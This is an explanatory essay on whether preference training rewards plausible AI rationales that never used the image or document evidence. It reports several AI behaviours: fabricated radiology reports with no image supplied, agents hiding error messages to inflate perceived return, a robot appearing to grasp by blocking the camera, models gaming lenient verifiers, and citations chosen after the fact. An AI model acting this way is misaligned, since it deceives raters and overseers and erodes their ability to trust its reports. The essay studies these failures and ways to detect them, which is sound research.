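# Do Raters Reward Plausible Explanations That Never Used the Evidence?

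## What it means for an explanation to use the evidence

When AI models answer questions about photographs, scans and documents, they usually add a few sentences on why the answer is right. Researchers call this explanation a rationale. The evidence is the image or text that the question is about, and the answer should be based on it. People read rationales to decide whether to trust an answer. Developers also ask people which of two responses they prefer, and train models on the choices. If raters like an explanation that merely sounds right as much as one based on the evidence, this training does not reward the model for using the evidence.

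Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray and report anything abnormal, but attached no X-ray. GPT-5 returned a report in the format that radiologists use. Under "Findings" it listed a heart outline of normal size, clear lungs and no fluid around them, and under "Impression" it listed no acute abnormality. A reader who saw only the report could not tell it from a report on a real, healthy chest. Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied.

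### Two kinds of task

Many of the relevant experiments use one of two kinds of task. In natural language inference, the evidence is a sentence called the premise. The model has to label whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, released 570,000 such pairs, which people wrote in a task based on image captions. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, had crowdworkers add explanations. In one example, the premise is that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that a man is touching a truck. The label is entailment, and the explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

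In visual question answering, the evidence is an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set the task of answering a free-form question about a picture, and published about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images. One question in this style, "Is the train on a track?", accompanies a photograph of a station. Nearly every train is on a track, so "yes" is a safe answer even without the image. The text prior is the information about an answer that comes from the question's wording and general knowledge. Medical versions of the task include VQA-RAD, with yes-or-no questions on radiology images, and ReXVQA, with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays.

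### Four properties that come apart

An answer with a rationale can be good in four ways. The answer can be correct. The rationale can be plausible if a rater finds it convincing, which depends on what the rater can see. It can be grounded if its claims about the evidence come from that evidence. It can be faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, took the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations from earlier work. They complained that many researchers blur it and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Researchers also confuse groundedness with faithfulness. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, define faithfulness as support from "the model's actual computation or the provided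 evidence", but a rationale can have either kind of support without the other.

Each of the four can hold alone.

- A correct answer. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to label pairs from the hypothesis alone, and another to write explanations from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs, 66 labels were right, while the explanations earned a score of 6.83 out of 100. Most of the correct labels therefore had no acceptable explanation to go with them. Since the two networks were separate, the explanations could not report how the labels came about either.
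- A plausible explanation. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning on images, gives the example of a model that explains a tilted shelf by an earthquake. The story is believable, and nothing in the picture supports it.
- A grounded explanation. Suppose a model answers that the train is not on a track, and adds that people are waiting on the platform. It took the people from the photograph. The answer is wrong, the people have no bearing on it, and the "no" came from somewhere else in the computation.
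- A faithful explanation. In one condition Asadi and colleagues told a model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, with a reason. Imagine a reply that picks option C because the longest option is usually right, where C is wrong. That is an accurate account of a bad method.

*RFEval* (2026) provides evidence for the last case. Its test gives a model reasoning in favour of a wrong answer and checks whether the model's final answer follows that reasoning. Models that followed it were faithful but wrong. After adjustment for differences between models and between tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

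The four also differ in how easy they are to measure. Researchers can check correctness against an answer key and measure plausibility with a survey, but they can't observe a model's reasoning directly. Every test of faithfulness therefore relies on a proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies can lead to different conclusions. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) says that most evaluations of models' explanations of themselves measure plausibility, and that training also favours it.

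### True of the evidence but not drawn from it

If the missing X-ray had shown a healthy chest, every line of GPT-5's report would have been true. The report would still have been ungrounded, because GPT-5 would have written the same thing if the X-ray had shown a diseased chest.

People also write such explanations. One visual entailment dataset uses the pairs and explanations of Camburu and colleagues but replaces each written premise with the photograph it describes. In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) noticed that this can leave explanations that draw on the caption instead of the photograph. For the hypothesis that a dog plays with a tennis ball, the human explanation is that jumping is how he plays. The annotator took "jumping" from a caption, so the explanation may fit the photograph without being based on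 it.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define the distinction for systems that retrieve documents, answer from them and cite them. They call a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally influenced it. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital may take "Berlin" from a retrieved document and cite that document. It may instead produce "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cite the same document because the words match. The output is identical in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the model used the document.

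An intervention can help distinguish explanations that used the evidence from plausible ones that did not. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) let a model answer from five passages, then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran it again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and for 3 percent on a set drawn from web pages. Without the planted words, the model almost never cited those passages for those claims. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57 percent for a much larger model, but without that control. The test is stronger evidence against the citation than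 against the answer, because the model may well have taken "Heath Ledger" from the right article both times and changed only the citation in response to the planted words.

The same idea applies to images. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (Rahman et al., 2026) treats reliance on the image as a property of the reasoning process and tests, among other things, whether behaviour changes when the visual evidence does. A rater who has the image can therefore check whether an explanation is true of it, but not where the explanation came from. So raters can penalise ungrounded text only when it is also false or irrelevant.

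### How a preference becomes a training signal

The best-known way to train on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model for high scores from the reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages.

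In a pairwise comparison, a rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the basic record includes the choice but not the reasons for it. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of video clips of simulated robots and instructed them: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This ties the signal to what the rater can witness. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a grasping task in which people watched through a single camera, and the robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to have a grip.

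To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that produces one number for a prompt and response. It is trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) averaged over the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, calls the result "a proxy trained from comparisons", a useful reminder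 when a reward score is treated as a measure of quality.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give responses with high scores, while a penalty, weighted by a number β, keeps it close to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds on a known solution to this problem. In the ideal model, the probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

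Under that solution, a small preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose they pick the ungrounded explanation over the grounded one in 60 percent of comparisons. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the ideal model's odds of writing the ungrounded explanation rather than the grounded one rise by a factor of about 58. Real training falls short of the ideal, and β varies, so this figure is only an illustration. If raters split evenly, the reward gap is zero and training doesn't change the odds.

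Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. When this expression is put into the Bradley-Terry formula, the rescaling term cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. This leaves a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model. The choice of method makes little difference to the question of evidence, since both start from the same picks.

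Rewarding correct answers instead of preferences does not clearly make explanations more likely to use the evidence. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers, and their citations changed about as often as those of the model they started from. The study could have detected a difference of roughly seven percentage points. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports a more positive result: after training on answers alone, rationales matched the image better by 6.1 points. It also points out that such a reward reinforces any rationale that leads to the right answer, whether or not the rationale is grounded in the image.

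### The two-by-two design

To find out what raters reward, an experimenter has to separately vary whether the explainer had the evidence and whether the rater has it.

| | Rater has the evidence | Rater does not |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer had the evidence | A | B |
| Explainer did not | C | D |

Marasović and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early text-only language model, to write rationales from the text of the task alone, and trained other versions that also received information extracted from the image. Crowdworkers judged whether each rationale supported the answer, in one condition with the image in view and in another without it. Every model was given the correct answer to justify, so differences in accuracy could not affect the ratings.

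In preference training, a rater compares two responses under the same view, so a preference is a difference within a column. The central comparison is between B and D. If D equals B, the preferences of raters without the evidence don't train the model towards grounded explanations, and if D is higher, they train it away from them. But D could also equal B because the model received the image and didn't use it, in which case the top row is no more grounded than the bottom one. Comparing A with C tests for this. If raters who have the image prefer A, then the image improved the text in ways that a person can check.

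A result with A above C and D at least equal to B would show that raters reward plausible explanations that aren't grounded in the evidence. It would be more worrying if C were as high as A, because the raters in C could have checked. But that result could also mean the text prior was good enough that the ungrounded explanations were true.

No single cell can establish any of this, since high marks in D are compatible with higher marks in B. The drop from D to C, where the same ungrounded explanations lose approval once raters see the image, is not enough either, because raters without the image may give everything higher marks. An increase that is equal for both responses cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. GPT-5's X-ray report belongs in the bottom row but in neither column, because the experiment did not ask people to rate it.

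The rows must also differ only in access to the evidence. If explanations written with the image are longer, or come from a more fluent model, raters' preference for length or fluency may be the only cause of a gap between B and D.

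## What theory predicts when raters cannot see the evidence

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what a model learns from raters who see less than it does. Their examples are software agents whose users read only a log file. The same mathematics applies to an explanation of an image the rater never sees.

### The return that the rater perceives

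A state, s, is everything that is true of an episode. For a question about an image, the state includes the image, the answer, the explanation and whether the answer is right. The true return G(s) is how good the episode is by the rater's own standards. The rater sees only an observation O(s), which here is the question, the answer and the explanation. Lang and colleagues work with sequences of states and observations, and a single rated answer is the simplest case.

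From an observation o, the rater forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each state that might lie behind it. The rater's estimate of the return is the average of G under that belief:

(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all states s

When raters compare two responses, they follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these estimates in place of the true returns. Standard training ignores this and treats their choices as verdicts on the episodes themselves. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore fits the perceived return, up to a constant:

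G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy (the model's rule for choosing outputs) with the highest average perceived return, J_obs, although the developer wanted the one with the highest average true return, J. The analysis extends to DPO.

G_obs depends on the state only through O(s), so two explanations with the same wording get the same reward, even if one model used the image and the other never received it, as with GPT-5 and the missing X-ray.

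*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a setting where a program can compute how good an explanation is. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and the program lists the features of the request that determined the decision. The researchers replaced this exact scorer with one that checks only whether the explanation names the right decision. The replacement scored the worse explanation higher 50.4 percent of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. When they trained a small language model against it, nearly every sample soon got full marks, and 137 of 150 training steps provided no learning signal. The true quality of the explanations barely changed, going from 0.731 to 0.714. Training against the exact scorer raised it to 0.871.

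### Two kinds of error and a theorem

A blind scorer that treats everything alike wastes the training. The outcome is worse if its mistakes favour one kind of output. Lang and colleagues split the mistakes in two:

- Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

They then define two failures, neither of which requires intent, by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its perceived return are both higher than the reference's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower.

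In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent has to install a driver and then CUDA. It can suppress error messages, so that a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as one it never attempted. Suppose that the CUDA installation works half the time and that a hidden failure is one point worse than a visible one. Honest logging then has an average true return of 3.5, and suppression has 3.0. If a rater who sees no mention of CUDA thinks a hidden failure is as likely as no attempt, the perceived averages are 3.5 for honest logging and 4.5 for suppression. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors. It favors honest logging only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

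They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work. The advisor learns more about that work, but no time is left to discuss what comes next.

Their main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that the state fully determines the observation. Let π* be a policy that maximises true return but not perceived return, and let π_obs maximise perceived return but not true return. Then, relative to π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

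The proof starts from the fact that at least one of the two errors is zero in any state, so E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G. Averaged over a policy's behaviour, overestimation minus underestimation therefore equals J_obs − J. This difference is larger for π_obs than for π*, because π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J. So π_obs must have higher overestimation than π*, or lower underestimation. Higher overestimation is deceptive inflation, because perceived return is also higher, and lower underestimation is overjustification, because true return is also lower.

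The theorem does little more than classify what has gone wrong when the policy that looks best isn't the best one. It doesn't establish how often that happens or how much worse the chosen policy is. Arunkumar and colleagues produced a clear case with a scorer that checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision and ignores irrelevant ones. The trained model began to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. Its score ended at 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

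### Two policies for explaining an image

Lang and colleagues do not discuss explanations of images, so the following example uses invented numbers. A right answer has a return of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the rater's estimate of the return is the probability they give to the answer being right.

Policy A uses the image and is right 95 percent of the time. It hedges ("there may be a faint opacity, though the image is slightly rotated"), and raters who can't see the image believe its answers with probability 0.70. Policy B ignores the image and guesses from the text alone. It is right 60 percent of the time, but its answers sound confident, and the raters believe them with probability 0.85.

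| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True return, J | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Perceived return, J_obs | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Average overestimation | 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 | 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34 |
| Average underestimation | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 | 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09 |

Raters overestimate wrong answers, which deserve 0, by the full amount of their belief, and underestimate right answers, which deserve 1, by the amount of their doubt. The figures satisfy the identity in the proof, since 0.035 − 0.285 = 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25 and 0.34 − 0.09 = 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25.

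B has the higher perceived return (0.85 versus 0.70), so an optimiser that maximises perceived return selects B, even though raters would choose it in only about 54 percent of comparisons.

Relative to A, policy B meets both definitions, but "deceptive inflation" describes it better. B meets that definition because overestimation rises almost tenfold and perceived return rises too. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because underestimation and true return both fall. B is otherwise unlike the PhD student, since it gives the rater no extra information. Underestimation falls because B has fewer right answers to undervalue, and the rater gives more credit for those because of its tone.

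The comparison leaves out a third option, policy C, which reads the image and also sounds sure, so it is right 95 percent of the time and raters' belief in its answers is 0.85. Raters without the image are indifferent between B and C. Their preferences therefore favour a confident tone, but a model that already has that tone gets no extra reward for using the image.

A separate line of theory suggests which side of such a tie training would favour. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts an economic model of employees who are paid for only part of their job. An AI agent divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent's weight on an uncovered dimension shrinks in proportion to how strongly the evaluation drives its behaviour, while every covered dimension keeps a larger share of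 its true weight. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent puts less effort into the uncovered dimensions than the developer would want. If reading the image takes effort and raters can't score it, training would drift from C to B. It is debatable how well an effort budget describes a network that processes every image it receives.

### How much checking is enough

Suppose that raters get the image for a random share q of the items and give those answers their true return, while the rest still get the perceived return. The average scores become:

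- Policy A: (1 − q) × 0.70 + q × 0.95 = 0.70 + 0.25q
- Policy B: (1 − q) × 0.85 + q × 0.60 = 0.85 − 0.25q

A overtakes B when 0.50q exceeds 0.15, which happens when q exceeds 0.30. In general, the threshold is B's lead in perceived return divided by the sum of that lead and A's lead in true return, which here is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.35) = 0.30.

The threshold rises as the text prior gets stronger. If B could guess right 90 percent of the time, A's lead in true return would be only 0.05, and raters would have to check more than 75 percent of the items. Less is at stake in that case because B's answers are nearly as good as A's, but B's explanations are just as ungrounded as before. Policy C, however, overtakes B as soon as raters check any items.

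These thresholds assume that the model can't tell which items raters will check. They also assume that a check reveals whether the answer is right, so B still keeps full credit for its lucky guesses.

Another way to check is to show raters what an answer leads to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied shopping advice, where a rater's satisfaction depends on a forecast that the chatbot can influence. They had a language model simulate the purchase and its outcome before a simulated rater gave feedback. The chatbot's claims do not affect the simulated outcome, so raising false hopes does not get it better feedback. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's real benefit fell below zero, but both rose when the rater saw simulated outcomes first.

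Developers could also penalize deception that the rater can't see. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a monitor that reads the agent's full record and reports deception, and a verifier that checks the report and sets a penalty. They start from an inequality, credited to Lang and colleagues, under which a worse policy can look best only if its extra evaluation error is at least as large as its shortfall in true return. In the example, B's evaluation error exceeds A's by 0.50, and its true return is 0.35 lower. Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier, the agent doesn't benefit from deception if the average penalty exceeds that extra error. This is stricter than the example needs, since any average penalty above 0.15 puts B behind A. A similar guarantee holds with an imperfect verifier if its errors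 stay below half the score for a correct report and the penalty is still large enough. The scheme suits agents whose tool calls are logged, but when a model answers a question about an image in one step, no log entry records whether the answer depended on the image.

### When preference still favours grounded explanations

All of this depends on the rater holding wrong beliefs that favour B. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the rater knows the policy and the environment completely and reasons perfectly. They call these assumptions unrealistic. A rater who knew how A and B behave would believe A's answers with probability 0.95 and B's with probability 0.60, and would choose A without seeing any images. Less knowledge can also be enough, because A wins once raters have learned to believe the sure-sounding answers with probability below 0.70. But the policy changes during training,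 so what raters learned about last month's model may not hold for this month's.

Grounded text may also look different from ungrounded text. A model that has the image can mention details that would be hard to guess, and raters may reward them. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, which covers this kind of signal, two actions are worth −1 and 2. Each produces its own telltale observation two-thirds of the time and the other action's observation one-third of the time. A rater who initially thinks both actions equally likely values the two observations at 0 and 1 respectively. The noise shrinks the gap from 3 to 1, but the rater still favours the better action. Experiments on raters with and without the image could test whether real explanations carry such a signal.

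Training may make specific details a less reliable signal, because the model writes the text that the rater reads. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an action as interfering if another action would have given the human a more informative observation. A model that invents specific details interferes in this sense, because raters can no longer treat detail as a sign that the model looked at the evidence.

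### Modelling what the rater believes

Standard training goes wrong partly because it assumes that raters see everything. Lang and colleagues ask whether developers who knew the rater's beliefs, B, exactly could recover the true return, G, from the rater's choices. The choices depend on G only through B·G, so developers can't detect any change to G that leaves B·G the same. Theorem 5.2 states that the choices determine G up to a constant and such changes, counting only those that some reward on individual states could produce. For a single rated answer, every such change counts, so if two different states produce the same text, ambiguity always remains, even with a perfect model of the rater.

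In the example, the choices depend on the value of a sure-sounding text, which is 0.85 × G(right) + 0.15 × G(wrong). The true values, G(right) = 1 and G(wrong) = 0, make this 0.85. Values of 0.85 and 0.85 give the same result, but would belong to someone who doesn't care whether a sure-sounding answer is right. Values of 0 and about 5.67 also give 0.85, and would belong to someone who wants the answer to be wrong. More comparisons do not help tell these people apart. Lang and colleagues also show that some returns that fit the choices can lead to worse policies than maximising perceived return.

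We can remove the ambiguity by assuming that the rater cares only about whether the answer is right, whatever its tone. The sure text is then worth 0.15 × (G(right) − G(wrong)) more than the hedged one. The sure text leads by 0.15 in the raters' choices, so a right answer must be worth exactly 1 more than a wrong one. Training now has the correct values, although the raters' choices still favour B.

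Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turn this into a general condition. They replace beliefs about whole episodes with beliefs about features, such as "right" and "wrong", and assume the return is a weighted sum of the features. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the observations, written as lists of numbers, can be combined to give every set of features that can occur. The beliefs (0.85, 0.15) and (0.70, 0.30) meet this condition. If the rater also cares whether the model used the image, there is a third value to find, and two kinds of text aren't enough to determine it.

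Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a slightly wrong model of the rater's beliefs leads to only a slightly wrong return. They also tested the approach on four versions of their software examples with a simulated rater. Standard training chose a suboptimal policy in all four, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained in that case under their theory.

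Using the recovered values in training still requires knowing which answers are right. Lang and Forré's framework assumes that a map from each episode to its true features is available. They suggest that large pretrained models could supply the features and estimate what raters believe about them, but did not test this. For questions about images, that would require a model that reads the image reliably enough to judge another model's answer.

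## Correct answers given without the evidence

The 60 percent success rate of policy B, which guessed from the text alone, was an invented number. Researchers have measured the real rate on many datasets, and it ranges from chance to nearly as high as with the evidence.

### Labels that leak through the wording

In natural language inference, a hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier that is given the hypothesis but not the premise. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on both, so such a classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained one on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from Bowman and colleagues, using fastText, a simple program that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0 percent of the test pairs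 correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 52 to 54 percent, compared with about 35 percent for the most common label.

The hypotheses revealed their labels because of how crowdworkers wrote them. Each worker saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false. Many took shortcuts. For a true sentence, they made the caption vaguer, with "animal" for a dog or "at least" before a number. For a neutral one, they added a purpose or a detail. For a false one, they used a negation or said someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample caption described two dogs running through a field, and the sample true sentence was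 "There are animals outdoors." Length was also a clue, because about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

The clues are a problem because they line up with the labels. They don't make any single pair wrong, and a classifier that learns that dogs are animals has learned something useful. Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4 percent on the easy pairs and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. The researchers took the gap as a sign that the models relied heavily on the clues. But 72.7 percent is far above chance on pairs where the clues pointed the hypothesis-only classifier to the wrong label, so the full model was probably using the premise too.

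Newer classifiers can still use the clues. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a small pretrained language model on SNLI hypotheses alone. The model's accuracy is given as 57.7 percent in the abstract and 45.8 percent in the results, so the exact figure is unreliable, but both are well above a third. Mathew also trained a full model with less weight on pairs that the hypothesis-only model answered confidently. The full model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85 to 45 percent, and its accuracy barely changed. Agreement is a poor measure of shortcut use, though, because even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model on every pair the latter got right, which would be 45.8 percent of pairs if the figure in the results is correct.

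In visual question answering, the equivalent is a question-only baseline, which answers without the image. Gururangan and colleagues cite three studies from 2016 and 2017 that found that leading systems exploited patterns in the questions and answers. They also cite a study in which systems meant to find the object a phrase refers to did well without reading the phrase.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out what a model loses in training if it ignores the image. They compare the best possible model that uses the image V with the best possible model that sees only the question Q. The gap between their training losses is

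I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is the uncertainty about the answer A, so the gap is how much the image reduces that uncertainty once the question is known. Suppose that 95 percent of the trains in a dataset are on a track and that the photograph always shows whether the train is on one. A model that reads every photograph perfectly then lowers its loss by only 0.29 bits per question. If half the trains were off the track, it would lower its loss by a full bit. Training on questions with lopsided answers therefore does little to teach a model to use the image. Ahmed and colleagues found that the image added between 1 and 77 percentage points of accuracy across ten domains, from chest X-rays to scanned documents.

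### Mirage scores

Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models from late 2025 and earlier: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two versions of Gemini (2.5-Pro and 3-Pro). They used six benchmarks. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME test general and academic understanding of images and videos, and VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and medicine. Each model answered every benchmark twice, once normally and once with the images left out and no mention of their absence. The result is a ratio:

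Mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

Without images, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with the medical ones towards the top. The prompts named the benchmark. In a separate test on two benchmarks, naming the benchmark raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests the model had learned patterns specific to those datasets or had seen some of the test questions in training.

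Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy gained by adding them. That would put every mirage score above 50 percent. But they give counts for three benchmarks, and on two of these, Gemini-3-Pro's counts contradict the claim. The scores below are calculated from those counts. For the last column, the accuracy of random guessing (20 percent for five options, 25 percent for four) is first subtracted from both accuracies.

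| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Mirage score | Above chance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
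| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The correction matters most when there are few options. Random guessing would get about half of VQA-RAD's yes-or-no questions right, so a model that scores 80 percent with the images would have a mirage score of about 63 percent even if the questions gave no clues to the answers. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, took 960 items from ten visual perception benchmarks and reduced each to two options. Without the image, Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 93.5 to 55.2 percent and GPT-6-Luna from 88.4 to 54.3. Their mirage scores would be 59 and 61 percent, but the correction would lower them to 12 and 11 percent. On the three benchmarks in the table, a quarter to nearly two-thirds remains after the correction, so those questions leak a good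 deal.

### Why telling a model to guess lowers its score

Benchmark builders often look for questions that can be answered without the image by removing it, telling a model it is missing and asking the model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess mode" with "mirage mode", in which the model gets the same question with no image and no warning. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guess mode on all three benchmarks in the table. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better in mirage mode in 23 and in guess mode in five.

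They suggest that a model told to guess works openly from general knowledge, such as which condition is most common. When it isn't told that the image is missing, it describes an image that would suit the question, drawing on associations from its training that it would not offer as reasons. They acknowledge that they inferred this mechanism and did not observe it. The guess prompt also differed by asking for a reason, which alone could push the model towards options that are easy to defend and away from ones that merely fit a pattern. A third prompt that asked for a reason but didn't mention the missing image could help separate the two explanations.

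Whichever is right, a guess prompt misses some of the questions that a model can answer without the image, so a benchmark filtered with one will contain more of these questions than it appears to.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA with the chest X-rays removed. On the held-out test set, the trained model outscored every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10 percent. It also wrote convincing explanations. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions during its original training.

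The training explains much of this. The model had seen 100,000 examples of how ReXVQA phrases its right and wrong options, and the test questions come from the same source. The SNLI classifier, a smaller model, learned from wording in the same way. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA's wording gives answers away, but much weaker evidence about how the frontier models reached their answers, since they may not have learned the same patterns.

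In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave a medical language model 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays without showing it the X-rays. It scored 55.3 percent overall, higher than two models that were given the X-rays. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8 percent because it answered yes to almost everything. A program that always answered yes would have scored 100 percent. On another 1,400 questions, where slightly fewer than half the correct answers were yes, the model scored 46.4 percent.

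### What B-Clean removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, for comparing models on questions that need the image. Every model first answers the whole benchmark in mirage mode. The filter then removes each question that any model got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with the images.

Without the images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, Gemini-2.5-Pro 468 and Gemini-3-Pro 335. At least one of the three models answered 802 of the questions correctly this way, and none answered the other 240. With the images restored, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 61.5 percent on all the questions but 15.4 percent on those 240. Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy dropped from 63.5 to 22.1 percent, and Gemini-3-Pro's from 68.8 to 23.2 percent.

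The filter also removes lucky guesses, so this result does not show the models' true visual ability. MicroVQA's questions have up to five options. If three models each picked one of five options at random and independently, the chance that at least one was right on a given question would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The filter would then remove about 508 of the 1,042 questions even if none of them leaked the answer. Real models make similar guesses, so luck removes fewer than that. If GPT-5.1 either knows an answer from the text or picks one of five options at random, its score of 43.8 percent means that it knew about 30 percent of the answers and guessed another 14 percent correctly. Roughly a third of its 456 "compromised" questions would then be lucky guesses.

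The filter also removes fair questions. GPT-5.1 got about 641 questions right with the images, of which 37 are among the 240 that remain and 604 were removed. It had answered only 456 of the removed questions correctly without images, so it got at least 148 of them right with the image and wrong without it. For Gemini-3-Pro, the same calculation gives more than 320. The filter removed these questions because another model, or a lucky guess, produced the right answer without the images.

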